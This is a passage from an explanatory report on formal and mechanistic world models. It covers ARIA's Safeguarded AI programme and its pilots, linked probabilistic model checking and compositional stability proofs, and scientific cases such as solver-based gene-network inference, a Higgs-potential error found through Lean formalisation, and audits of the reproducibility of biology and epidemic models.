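The monitor's accuracy depends on how often it uses each network, which the controller sets based on the monitor's accuracy. ULTIMATE handles such circular dependencies by building a graph of all the dependencies and finding groups of models that depend on one another. It works through the groups in order, so that each one has its outside inputs before ULTIMATE solves it. Within a group, it writes one equation for each shared value and solves the equations together. For some simple types of model, the checker can supply these equations as algebraic formulas. For the rest, ULTIMATE tries values, runs the checkers and adjusts the values until they match the checkers' results as closely as possible.

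Calinescu and colleagues prove that the procedure finishes and returns the correct value for the linked models, but the linking can itself distort the answer. Another of their case studies joins a night-time motion sensor to a smart light. The sensor's chance of detecting something depends on the light, and the light's next level depends on its current level and on whether the sensor detected anything.

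Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor detects movement in 20 per cent of checks in dim light and in 80 per cent in bright light. After a detection, the light is always bright. Without a detection, a bright light dims half the time and a dim one stays dim. In a single model of both devices, a dim light turns bright with probability 0.2 and a bright one dims with probability 0.1. The light is therefore bright two-thirds of the time, and the sensor detects movement in 60 per cent of checks.

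Linked models exchange only averages, so the light's model uses one detection rate for dim and bright periods alike. Let h be the share of time that the light is bright and d the average detection rate. The equations are

d = 0.2 + 0.6h and h = 2d / (1 + d)

and their solution has the light bright 82 per cent of the time and a detection in 69 per cent of checks. Both figures are too high, because a dim light tends to stay dim precisely when the sensor detects little, and the average hides this. An engineer who spots the problem can merge the two models into one, but the merged model is larger and takes longer to check. Software that joins models automatically makes it easier to miss.

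The York group ran five case studies on a laptop and averaged each time over ten runs.

| Case study | Linked models | What the group calculated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-assisted dressing | 4 | Lowest achievable probability of failure | 3.1 s |
| Motion sensor and light | 2 | Chance of detecting a large object; power used by the light | 2.3 s; 3.0 s |
| Two mobile robots and a human supervisor | 3 | Expected number of failed robots; expected cost of the supervisor's help | 0.03 s each |
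| Currency trading and a power-saving disk | 2 | Expected time to complete a trading workflow | 1.5 s |
| Two robots crossing a grid | 2 | Highest sum of the robots' chances of arriving without a collision | 2.6 s |

These speeds make it practical to explore "what if" questions. In the supervisor case, a person can try to free a stuck robot by remote control or use a hard reset, which costs more but is more likely to work. The group varied the number of remote attempts from one to four and plotted failures against cost. A manager could use that plot today without any proof about an AI system.

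The systems are small, however. Two robots on a seven-by-seven grid have about 2,400 possible pairs of positions, while a model of an epidemic or a national power grid can have vastly more states. The inputs are also mostly illustrative. Outside the dressing example, the paper's listed parameters are preset values, such as a 5 per cent chance that a square contains an obstacle. The group checked its models with several model checkers and had at least two researchers review the specifications. This should catch errors of calculation and transcription, but the group did not compare the predictions with the behaviour of real robots, lights or disks.

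In the supervisor case, the links give the supervisor's model one success probability for each robot. The model can calculate the expected number of failures from these, because averages add up whether or not the robots tend to fail together. But it can't calculate the chance of losing both robots on the same day, which is the same kind of probability needed for the town with two electricity feeders.

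### Stability, part by part

ULTIMATE passes probabilities between models. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) examine when engineers can instead combine certificates, using proofs about the parts of a system to prove a property of the whole. ARIA funded both authors.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer proves a guarantee about a part's outputs that holds as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. The water level in the tank stays between 3.5 and 6.5 metres if the town draws 0.5 to 1.5 metres an hour and the pump can deliver 2 metres an hour. The pump can deliver that much if its voltage stays within limits, and the substation's guarantee is that it will. Each guarantee satisfies the next part's assumption, so engineers can analyse the tank, pump and substation separately. If the electricity company replaces the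 substation, it only has to show that the new one meets the same guarantee.

Write s for the state of a part, i for its input, u(s, i) for its next state and v(s) for its output. Let φ pick out the safe states, α the permitted inputs and γ the promised outputs. The engineer has to prove two things:

φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

A safe part stays safe as long as its inputs meet their requirements, and it meets its own guarantee while it is safe. Capucci and Myers give the wiring between parts a certificate of nearly the same form. If the wiring and every part have valid certificates, so does the whole system. Capucci and Myers also prove that a detailed model inherits the certificate of a simpler model that correctly tracks it, so an engineer can do the proof on the simpler model.

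Stability needs more than yes-or-no conditions, because it matters how strongly a system returns to rest. Suppose the voltage in one district is off target by x, and x changes at the rate −x + a, where a is an outside disturbance. Then x² works as a Lyapunov function. It changes at the rate −2x² + 2ax, which is never more than −x² + a². So x² shrinks whenever x is larger in magnitude than the disturbance, and x returns to zero once the disturbance stops.

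If the first district disturbs a second one, whose error y changes at the rate −y + x, then by the same argument y² changes at a rate of at most −y² + x². When the two bounds are added, the x² terms cancel and leave −y² + a², so x² + y² is no longer a usable certificate. Doubling the first district's weight fixes this, since 2x² + y² changes at a rate of at most −x² − y² + 2a². Capucci and Myers have a general rule for combining certificates in this way. They call the margin "slack", and a combination is valid only if enough slack remains after the parts are joined.

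The rule is most useful for loops. Suppose each district disturbs the other with strength k, so that the rates are −x + ky and −y + kx. Each district is stable alone. With k = 0.5, the sum x² + y² shrinks, so the pair is stable too. With k = 2, the two errors amplify each other and grow without limit. The certificates then can't be combined, because the weight on the first district would have to be both more than 4 and less than a quarter. A failed combination does not always mean the system is unstable, since the parts' certificates may be too loose, but it shows the engineer which connection to examine.

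ARIA's idea of replaceable parts requires this result, which is so far only theoretical. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to later work, as well as an extension to certificates for systems with random behaviour. A limit on the probability of harm would require that extension.

### What CatColab lets a scientist do

Myers works at the Topos Institute, a non-profit research organisation that applies category theory, the mathematics of how things compose. The institute makes CatColab, a web program for building models with colleagues, which ARIA cites in its revised thesis. A scientist opens a notebook, chooses a kind of diagram, such as a causal loop diagram, Petri net or database schema, and adds the parts one at a time. Each kind of diagram has its own rules and analyses.

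A causal loop diagram needs no numbers. A fisheries scientist might record that more fish attract more boats, and that more boats leave fewer fish. CatColab can find this loop and classify it as balancing, because one positive link and one negative link multiply to a negative. If the scientist adds that more boats bring more political support for subsidies, and that subsidies bring more boats, the program also finds a reinforcing loop. These two loops are easy to find by eye, but people will miss some in a diagram with fifty arrows.

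An epidemiologist could use a Petri net to model an epidemic. In this model, an infection turns one healthy person and one infected person into two infected people, and a recovery turns one infected person into a recovered one. Given a rate for each event, CatColab derives the differential equations and plots the epidemic. Because the epidemiologist doesn't write the equations separately, the diagram that colleagues discuss always matches the equations that the computer solves. CatColab cannot check whether the disease really behaves this way, which still takes data.

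### The pilots

In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4m for about ten teams to test its approach in particular industries. It wanted to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would have no economic value beyond ordinary AI's. Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The pilots were preparatory, so even a very good one would have ended with test problems and a plan rather than a working system. ARIA asked the teams to learn what customers needed, find data or simulators, and write test problems ranging from simple to complex. The teams were to draft their models by hand or use existing ones, because the AI tools for writing models did not exist yet. The products were meant to come from a second phase, where two to four teams would share a further £8.4m (the call also gives the figure as £8.2m).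 ARIA hoped an operator would be using one of the products in its daily work by 2028.

ARIA's home page features a pilot in which HASH, a start-up that makes modelling software, modelled biopharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses. HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test products meant to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. ARIA gives no figures for either effect.

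HASH also makes Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets, which feeds into ARIA's toolkit. Petri nets are well suited to supply chains. For example, a model might let a batch of vaccine leave the factory only when one token marks that quality control has released it and another marks that a refrigerated lorry is free. Software can check every possible order of events and show that an unreleased batch never leaves. This check would be useful to a factory manager whether or not an AI system runs the warehouse.

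Oxford led two of the pilots. One, SAGEflex, concerned the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain's grid will have to coordinate. The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that one central controller could not handle the computing and communication. The team proposed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error to make decisions that also work for the other devices. It planned to develop safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform for comparing such systems. The announcements describe these plans but no results. According to them, grid operators have not adopted the method because it comes without safety guarantees. If that is right and the proofs fail, the test problems would still be useful, but much of the expected benefit would be lost because operators would still lack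 those guarantees.

Oxford's other pilot dealt with AI systems that manage business processes. The team planned to model each process by the probabilities of moving from one step to the next, and to check the models with PRISM.

SAINTES, at the University of Exeter, worked on decision support for power grids. Two of its leaders appear to have co-written *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a public set of grid simulations, though it is unclear whether ARIA funded the work. *PowerZooJax* offers five tasks for training and testing AI controllers. In one, a controller schedules 54 generators on a standard test network of 118 connection points, using British demand data. In another, it runs a data centre with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator for a day, in five-minute steps.

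The simulations are mechanistic, and most of the work on them went into speed. If a cable runs from a substation past three houses that use 2, 3 and 4 kilowatts, its three stretches carry 9, 7 and 4 kilowatts, ignoring losses. Ordinary software starts at the far end of the cable and adds up the loads one stretch at a time. PowerZooJax stores a table of which houses each stretch supplies, so one matrix multiplication gives all three flows, and a graphics processor can do this for many simulated grids at once. The paper reports large speed-ups over ordinary simulators. By comparison, training and testing the controllers for an earlier grid benchmark took about 120,000 hours of processor time.

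PowerZooJax counts overloaded lines and voltage violations separately from a controller's score, so a low operating cost cannot mask unsafe control. It measures how often a controller breaks the limits in simulation, but provides no proof about cases that were not simulated. Engineers can still use it to compare controllers, which is roughly all a grid model is good for without proofs.

The University of York received £460,000 for SAFER-ADS, which asked how developers could safely use frontier AI models inside a complete automated driving system. The work took place in simulated environments, so its only users were researchers. Other pilots covered radio networks (Net AI), ageing infrastructure (the AI company Mind Foundry and the engineering consultancy WSP) and biopharmaceutical manufacturing (the University of Birmingham). ARIA's home page has no details of what these three modelled or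 measured.

### The turn to software

ARIA had also set aside £18m for a single non-profit organisation to train AI systems to write world models and find proofs. It cancelled that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model over the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the award was meant to produce. He had already told colleagues that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, and its chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

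The £18m went to the toolkit. That is a large addition, since ARIA's original call for the toolkit's software, in early 2025, was worth £14.2m, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

ARIA then announced that it would not go ahead with the second phase of applications for physical systems. The pilots would run to their planned end, and ARIA would consider extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. The planned £8.4m therefore never reached a grid operator or a drug company through that phase, and ARIA has not published an account of where the money went. It redirected the applications strand to cybersecurity and has since put £22m into eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware correct. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The average award is £2.75m, compared with about £0.6m for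 a pilot.

This reversed an earlier decision. In its 2024 call, ARIA had set verified software aside because the AI community already thought it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission was to change what people think possible. ARIA also noted that in software the world model is implicit in the specification. A proof that a firewall drops every forbidden packet needs an exact description of the program and the rules, but hardly any description of weather, markets or people. So most of the £22m will probably produce proofs, and few models that an epidemiologist or planner could use.

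### What ARIA now wants the models for

The revised thesis of May 2026 still includes models of the physical world. ARIA lists energy dispatch, transmission planning, water systems, vaccine supply and epidemiology among possible later uses. Some would be planning tools that give recommendations with guarantees relative to a model, and others would be automatic controllers with a monitor and a backup.

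ARIA now expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the models, with people steering and auditing their work. It wants a database that stores models and proofs as structured objects and accepts a change only if the required proof still holds. The tank example shows why this could help ordinary engineering teams too. Suppose the level must stay below 8 metres. One engineer installs a pump that adds 3 metres an hour, which raises the highest possible level to 7.5 metres. Another keeps the old pump but sets it to run until the level reaches 6 metres instead of 5, which also gives a maximum of 7.5. Each change is safe alone, but together they allow 8.5 metres, because the larger pump can start an hour with the level just under 6 metres and raise it by 2.5 metres when the draw is smallest. Ordinary version-control software compares lines of text and could merge the two changes without a warning.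 ARIA's database should reject the merge and report which limit it would break.

For now this is a design goal. It is also a good reason to write models formally, even if no one proves a general AI system safe.

### Why the second phase disappeared

ARIA may have made the change because it saw faster results in software. Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that feedback comes much sooner in information technology and that the programme had to make a difference sooner because AI was advancing so quickly. The programme ends in 2027, and a grid operator could easily take longer than that to approve a new control system. The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and after each cycle a separate team attacks what they have built. Cybersecurity was also an urgent need. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA argues that AI is making flaws easier to find, and that a defender must close every entrance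 while an attacker needs only one.

ARIA may instead have dropped the second phase because the pilots convinced it that models of physical systems were worth less than it had hoped. The timing gives this some support. ARIA had planned to choose the second-phase projects in early 2026 based on the pilots' results, and it dropped the phase as the pilots were finishing. A very successful pilot might have persuaded ARIA to keep the phase, and a funder has little reason to publicise disappointing results.

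Still, the first reading fits the evidence better. ARIA said it was considering extensions for the best pilots, and it kept their fields on its list. It also gave a reason that has little to do with how useful a grid model is to grid operators. The pilots were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than releasing it as a general chatbot, at a time when ARIA thought developers might hold back their most dangerous systems. Developers released very capable systems anyway, and ARIA came to think an international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, so the demonstration lost much of its audience.

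The decision shows that ARIA expected money spent on proofs about software to achieve more in the two years it had left than money spent on models of grids and factories. Someone planning a power network for the next forty years could reasonably rank the two the other way.

HASH has made a different choice from ARIA. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, wrote in May 2026 that the company still thinks world modelling matters and will keep investing in it. His account is partly an advertisement, because HASH sells a platform for building such models and uses the same page to look for industrial partners. Still, the investment suggests that the company expects paying customers. A drug manufacturer's delivery times before and after it adopted one of the models would be better evidence that the models are useful.

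ARIA has not ruled out a return to physical systems. According to its thesis, it may issue another call for applications in 2027 if progress justifies it. But the programme is due to end that December, so a new team would have very little time to get a model into use.

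## Discoveries and errors found with formal models in science

ARIA aimed its pilots at industry, but scientists elsewhere have used formal models for more than a decade, and not to certify AI systems. An early example is research on mouse embryonic stem cells, which can keep copying themselves or specialise, for instance as brain or heart cells. Biologists call the cells pluripotent as long as they can still do both. *Theorem Prover Sheds New Light on Stem-Cell Behavior*, Knies's account of the research for Microsoft, reports that biologists already knew of about 20 genes that keep a cell pluripotent. They did not know how those genes affect one another, and there are billions of possible combinations.

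Sara-Jane Dunn and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, took on the problem in *Defining an essential transcription factor program for naïve pluripotency* (2014). Modellers usually propose one network of genes, simulate it, and adjust it until it behaves like the cell. Dunn's team instead used a solver, a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds a case that satisfies them all or proves that there is none. The team built its tool on Z3, a Microsoft solver that engineers also use to prove software correct, and used it to search for gene networks that satisfied conditions taken from laboratory results.

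### Every network that fits

Yordanov, Dunn and colleagues (2016) explain the procedure in *A method to identify and analyze biological programs through automated reasoning*. The biologist lists the genes and outside signals, treating each as either on or off. The biologist then lists the interactions, such as "gene A switches on gene B", and marks each as definite if several reliable experiments support it or possible if the evidence is thinner. Doubtful interactions stay on the list as possible, because assuming that an interaction is absent is as strong as assuming that it is present. Four possible interactions give 2⁴ = 16 networks, since each may be present or absent.

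Every gene also needs a rule for how it responds when only some of its activators or repressors are on. The method offers 20 such rules, and the biologist can leave the choice open. Finally, each experiment becomes a condition, for example that certain genes end up off and stay off in a cell that loses a certain signal.

A small invented example shows how predictions come out of this. Suppose that gene A, gene B or both may switch on gene C, and that nothing else does. If both do, C may need only one of them or may need the two together. One experiment shows that C is on when A and B are both on. Four networks fit:

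- only A affects C;
- only B affects C;
- either is enough;
- C needs both.

If the biologist disables both A and B, C is off in all four networks, so the method predicts that C will be off. The solver establishes this by searching for a network that fits the data and leaves C on, and proving that none exists. If the biologist disables only A, C turns off in two of the networks and stays on in the other two. The method then makes no prediction, but it has identified a useful experiment, because either result would rule out two of the four networks.

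This is an example of Knightian uncertainty, because the biologist has a set of possible networks but no grounds for assigning probabilities to them. If the biologist gave every network equal probability, the probability of each explanation of the cell's behaviour would depend on how the list was drawn up. Suppose that a doubtful interaction is compatible with the data under one explanation but not under another. Adding it as a possibility doubles the number of networks behind the first explanation, although nobody has learned anything new. Yordanov and colleagues avoid this problem by making a prediction only if it holds in every network that fits the data.

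A Knightian answer that is too vague for a planner can still help a scientist, since it shows where to look next. But the more interactions a biologist treats as possible, the more networks fit the data and the fewer predictions they all share.

The simplest network that explained the known behaviour of the stem cells had 12 components, 16 interactions and three input signals, making it far smaller than the diagrams biologists had been drawing. Dunn and colleagues then predicted how cells would respond to combinations of genetic changes, including some responses that were far from obvious. Laboratory experiments confirmed 70 per cent of the predictions.

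That score is hard to judge without a baseline. If each test had two possible outcomes, blind guessing would have got about half of them right, and a crude rule such as "any two changes together end self-renewal" might have done better if most pairs of changes did so. But the wrong predictions are more informative than an ordinary model's mistakes. When every network that fits the data gives the same wrong answer, the error can't come from picking the wrong network from the set. Either an experiment was misleading or the real cell is not in the set, perhaps because the list lacks a gene or because "on" and "off" are too coarse. The biologist can add the failed result as a new condition and search again. If no network fits any more, the original assumptions have to change.

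Yordanov and colleagues also applied the method to an existing model of how yeast cells divide. An earlier team had built a network of 12 regulators that went through the phases of division in the right order. Yordanov's group marked its 29 interactions as optional, which allows 536,870,912 networks, and found that 4,480 of them, about one in 120,000, reproduce the cycle. The data therefore rule out nearly all the candidates but don't single out the published network. Only 11 interactions appear in all 4,480 networks, and the smallest of these networks have just 16 interactions. The group then predicted which gene deletions would stop the cycle and at which phase, and all but one of the predictions agree with published experiments. This is weaker evidence than the stem-cell tests because the experiments had already been done.

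Ordinary simulation could probably have done the same for the yeast cycle with some computing effort, since a modern computer can run half a billion small networks one after another. But if each of the 12 regulators may follow any of 20 rules, there are about four million billion combinations of rules, even before choosing which regulators interact. The formal language is essential here because it lets the solver reason about all the networks together without listing them. *Modeling the C. elegans germline stem cell genetic network using automated reasoning* applies the approach beyond its inventors' examples, to find the networks that fit what biologists know about stem cells in a roundworm.

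### A floor in each direction

A formal model has exposed an old mistake in physics. The Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles, contains one Higgs field. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, adds a second. The extended model's potential is a formula that gives an energy for every setting of the two fields. This energy must have a lower limit, or the fields could keep falling to lower energies and never settle. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem about exactly when this limit exists, and their paper became a standard reference.

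*Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) reports that a physics paper's theorem about the stability of this potential is false. Tooby-Smith found the error while trying to add the theorem to Physlib, a shared physics library written in Lean, a programming language for definitions and proofs in which software checks every step. Tooby-Smith had expected the work to be a formality, having chosen the paper because it was mathematical and therefore easy to formalise and likely to be right.

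The error takes only a little algebra to see. Any setting of the fields has an overall size K and a direction k, which is a vector (k₁, k₂, k₃) of length at most 1. The potential is

V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. Consider one direction at a time. If J₄ is positive, the K² term dominates once K is large, so V has a lowest value. If J₄ is zero, V still has a lowest value as long as J₂ is not negative. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable if and only if one of these two conditions holds in every direction.

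The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It gives each direction a floor, but the floors can get deeper and deeper from one direction to the next. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Both are zero in the direction k₁ = 1, so V is zero there however large K is. Now turn away from that direction by an angle θ, towards negative k₂. The lowest value of V becomes

−J₂² / (4J₄) = −¼ cot²(θ/2)

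At 90 degrees this is −0.25, at 10 degrees about −33, and at 1 degree about −3,300. A small enough angle brings it below any given number, so the potential has no lower limit even though it passes the test in every direction.

The weaker claim that every direction has a lower bound had replaced the stronger claim that one lower bound holds for every direction. The two are easy to confuse in prose, but in Lean they are different formulas, and a proof of the weaker does not pass as a proof of the stronger.

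Tooby-Smith also proved that a replacement test is correct. It requires a single number c ≥ 0 such that, in every direction, J₄ is not negative and, wherever J₂ is negative, J₂² is at most 4cJ₄. The number c then limits how deep the floor can be in any direction. The new test is harder to apply because it requires finding c, and it is not known whether a simpler correct test exists.

The mistake affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. Many physicists look only at the K² term when they study stability, and the 2006 paper's conclusions about that term are still correct. Tooby-Smith expects no large effect on later work and does not think the error matters much for the paper's other results, such as those on particle masses.

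To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, the error in the Higgs paper is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found by formalising it. Earlier efforts, such as Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati's 2025 formalisation of a theorem in quantum information, had revealed only minor imprecisions. But the Higgs paper was also one of the first that anyone had tried to formalise, so Tooby-Smith worries that there are many such errors. If it was among the first ten, and only 1 per cent of papers contain an error like this, the chance of finding at least one in those ten was about 10 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably higher than 1 per cent, but a single case isn't enough to tell whether it is 3 per cent or 30 per cent.

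Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions mean what a physicist has in mind. If somebody had defined a stable potential as one that is bounded below along each direction separately, Lean would have accepted a proof of the 2006 condition, and the error would have entered the library as a verified theorem. Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively and regards that as an extra assurance, because a person wrote and checked each statement. As AI systems take over more of the proving, people will still need to read the definitions. That is manageable in this case, because the definition of stability takes one line and the potential it refers to takes about twenty.

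### Climate decisions with the assumptions declared

Unlike the stem-cell network and the Higgs theorem, the formal model in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty* (Botta, Brede and colleagues, 2023) is for comparing decisions, specifically about greenhouse gas emissions. It is written in Idris, a dependently typed language. In most programming languages, a type specifies what kind of thing a value is, so that software can reject an attempt to add a name to a number. A dependent type can also refer to particular values and state propositions. A program can then include a proof that its answer has some property, and the computer checks the proof along with the program.

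In the model, humanity acts as a single decision maker who chooses once a decade whether to start a green transition or delay it. The world has eight possible states, depending on whether the transition has started, whether wealth is high or low, and whether severe climate damage is already unavoidable. A decision fails to take effect 10 per cent of the time. A fixed list of actions can't account for this uncertainty, so the program looks for a policy, which *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (2016) defines as a function from states to controls, meaning that it gives one choice for each state. The program works backwards from the last decade to the first, and Idris checks a proof that no other sequence of policies does better.

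Botta and colleagues use this to measure how much a decision matters, by comparing the best option with the worst. Take the first decade, when wealth is high, and suppose the only goal is to keep it high for the next one. Starting the transition leads to low wealth with probability 0.7 and delaying it does so with probability 0.3. Because either decision can fail, the chance of low wealth is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

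for a decision to start and 0.34 for a decision to delay. The choice therefore matters by 0.32. In a state where the transition is already under way, there is only one option and the difference is zero. The type of the available options depends on the state, so Idris would reject a policy that tried to delay a transition after it had begun.

The types are more useful for exposing assumptions that ordinary code tends to hide. The modeller has to declare how to value an outcome, how to add up values over time, and how to summarise an uncertain result in one figure. Many models use the average. Someone who cares about the worst case would get a different answer in the example above. Low wealth is possible whether one starts or delays, so the worst case is the same and the choice does not matter to them.

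Botta and colleagues point to a proof that working backwards step by step gives the right value for a whole run only if the figure used to summarise uncertainty meets certain conditions. An average meets them, but a median does not. Suppose that a benefit of 1 arrives independently with probability 0.4 in each of two decades. The median benefit in a single decade is 0, so a program that works backwards with medians reports a total of 0. The chance of getting nothing in either decade is 0.36, so the true median total is 1. Ordinary code would return the wrong total without raising an error, but anyone writing out the proof would have to notice the conditions.

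Formal checking does not make the model's numbers right. Botta and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves and call their eight states a very crude simplification. They can write a requirement into the program, for example that starting the transition is at least as likely to bring low wealth as high wealth. A checker can then reject a 0.4 probability of low wealth, but it will accept both 0.7 and 0.95. They found that doing the right thing stays rational over a wide range of uncertainties, even as the chance of success shrinks. This result applies to the process they specified, and a government would need better-founded probabilities before acting on it.

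They overstate the case when they argue that formal proofs are the only guarantee a climate policy adviser can give because nobody can test the advice by experiment. Researchers can measure how quickly carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere and study what past energy policies did to employment. The proof also covers the smaller risk, that the optimiser made a mistake. Only four of the eight states offer a choice, which makes 16 policies per decade and 4,096 sequences over three decades, so an ordinary program could check the optimiser by trying every sequence. For a model of this size, the declared assumptions are more useful than the certified optimum. That could change with a model that has too many sequences to try.

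### What goes missing from published models

All of these cases come from researchers who finished the work and had something to report. A biologist whose solver returned no predictions, or a physicist who gave up halfway through a proof, would probably not have written a paper about it. Published cases can therefore show that formal models are sometimes useful in science, but not how often attempts succeed or how much effort goes into failed ones.

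This problem affects audits of ordinary models less, because the auditor starts with a list of models and counts the failures. In systems biology, where researchers use equations to describe processes inside cells and organisms, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) tried to rebuild 455 published models from their papers for *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*. They ran each model in different software from that used originally, and counted it as reproduced if it matched at least one of the main simulation figures. Each model took about a week on average.

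Only 233 of the 455 models, or 51 per cent, worked as published. The auditors got another 40 working by correcting mistakes themselves and 13 with help from the original authors, most of whom did not reply. The remaining 169, or 37 per cent, never worked. The real failure rate is probably higher, because models that looked hopeless were less likely to be included in the sample. *Making PBPK models more reproducible in practice*, which is about models of how drugs move through the body, repeats a much higher failure rate of over 95 per cent for more than 1,200 models. That figure comes from a personal communication, so Tiwari's count is the better guide.

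The table shows why the 169 failed and what a formal language could have done about it. Some models had more than one fault.

| Fault | Models | Would a formal language have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter values | 52 | Yes, if the authors had published the file they ran |
| Missing starting values | 44 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Inconsistent equations | 36 | Partly, depending on how the authors write the model |
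| Cause unclear | 70 | Nobody can tell |

Missing values are the easiest fault to prevent. The authors must have had the numbers, because a simulation cannot run without them, but they left them out of the paper. Of the 99 models with a known fault, 63 lacked only such numbers. Software that will not run an incomplete model would help, as long as the authors share what they ran. It would not help with a number that nobody has measured, such as how fast a certain protein breaks down in a living person.

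The way a model is written affects the risk of wrong signs and missing terms. A biologist who types equations by hand can type a plus for a minus and still get a valid equation. If the biologist instead draws a Petri net in a program such as CatColab, the software derives the equations. For a reaction that turns substance A into substance B, it subtracts from A and adds to B, which prevents this kind of error. The equations will still lack any reaction that the biologist forgot to draw.

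No checker can detect a misplaced decimal point. Suppose a cell makes 2 units of a protein an hour and half of the existing protein breaks down each hour, so the rate is 0.5. The amount settles at 2 / 0.5 = 4 units. If the paper misprints the rate as 0.05, the amount settles at 40. Both results are mathematically valid, so finding the mistake requires comparing them with data or with the published figure.

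A formal language can catch some unit errors, such as adding a concentration to a time or equating litres with grams. But in one of the mistakes that Tiwari and colleagues describe, a paper gave a value in micromoles per litre that should have been in nanomoles per litre, making it a thousand times too large. Both are units of concentration, so the check passes. Software would detect the error only if the model gave the same quantity in two places, or if the author had declared a plausible range.

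The audit also provides a rough test of whether a common language is enough to make results reproducible. SBML is a standard format for biological models that about 280 software tools can read. Authors had submitted 66 of the 455 models in SBML, and 29 of those (44 per cent) still did not reproduce their paper's results directly. Of the other 389, which the auditors encoded themselves from the papers, 50 per cent did not. With only 66 models in the first group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

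SBML can express every equation in these models, so its limits were not the reason. More likely, the numbers in the file no longer matched those used to produce the printed figure. A stricter language would not prevent this unless somebody generated the figures from the file and checked them again after every change. ARIA's planned database would accept a change to a model only if the required proofs still held, which is closer to what was needed here than a new notation. It could in principle also require that the figures stay the same.

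Exact semantics help with the narrower problem of getting different simulation programs to give the same results for the same computational experiment. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* calls this verification and distinguishes it from reproducing a paper's claims. If a language defines exactly what a model means, two programs are less likely to give different results, though their results can still match when the model is bad. Matching one figure shows that the paper describes its model properly, but a model with the wrong mechanism can match the figure as easily as one with the right mechanism.

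### 940 inputs

CovidSim, the epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, helped turn British policy towards suppressing COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. Analysts who later reran the original code reproduced Imperial's published results exactly, but only on one cloud computing service. Their attempt on a Linux machine failed. A formal language would probably have prevented that, since a model with exact semantics should give the same answer on any computer.

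Uncertainty in the inputs was a larger problem. CovidSim has 940 inputs, many of which play no part in a simulation of Covid. With advice from the Imperial team, the analysts examined 60 and found 19 that substantially affected the results. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The standard deviation of the inputs was about 20 per cent of their averages. For predicted deaths, it was 61 per cent of the average in the scenario with stricter controls and 39 per cent in the other, so the code amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first scenario and twofold in the second.

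Epidemic forecasts unavoidably amplify some errors in their assumptions. If each patient infects 10 per cent more people than expected, there are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as many new infections after ten rounds of transmission. A formal version of CovidSim would have amplified such errors too, because the growth comes from the disease rather than the programming language.

Under the stricter scenario, the current version of the code predicts 9,500 deaths with Imperial's standard settings. The average over all the runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times Imperial's original figure. A single prediction would not have shown this spread. Under the looser scenario, a single run might suggest 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other plausible inputs gave the same total in under 200 days, a difference that a hospital planner would want to know about. The analysts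 produced these ranges with ordinary software, as any careful modeller can, but a formal language could store them in the model itself.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in one scenario and two-thirds in the other:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious;
- the delay before people with symptoms isolate;
- how far social distancing reduces contacts.

Doctors can measure the time to infectiousness once they have enough patients. The other two depend on what people and governments do and were very hard to predict.

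The analysts had no evidence that favoured any value within a range, so they treated all values in it as equally likely. This assumption turns Knightian uncertainty into Bayesian uncertainty, as when the water engineer gives two unknown cases equal weight. The alternative is to report only the lowest and highest results. The highest would be more than five times the lowest, and a minister choosing between two kinds of lockdown might find that their ranges overlap almost completely.

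Recorded deaths in Britain fell largely outside even the full range of predictions in both scenarios. Simulated infections also took off too slowly, which suggests that the epidemic had started earlier than Imperial assumed. But the Imperial team had not claimed that its settings would match the death count over the following months. Its main conclusions, that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, required much less precision.

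No formal language would have corrected the starting date or supplied a mechanism that the modellers had left out. The stem-cell method suggests a partial remedy, which is to write down several rival versions of the model and discard those that contradict the data. An epidemiologist could have listed a dozen starting dates and a few patterns of contact, then kept whatever matched the deaths recorded so far. This is easy for a simple model, but for a code with 940 inputs and a whole country of simulated individuals, the problem would be far larger than one with 12 genes that are either on or off. The epidemiologist would probably have to simplify the model a great deal before a solver could help.

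## Forecasting contests between mechanistic and learned models

The most serious objection to ARIA's plan is that scientists and planners may have little use for readable models in any language if learned simulators predict better than any of them and keep improving as computing gets cheaper. For example, an epidemiologist could train a learned simulator to predict hospital admissions instead of simplifying a program like CovidSim so that a solver can use it.

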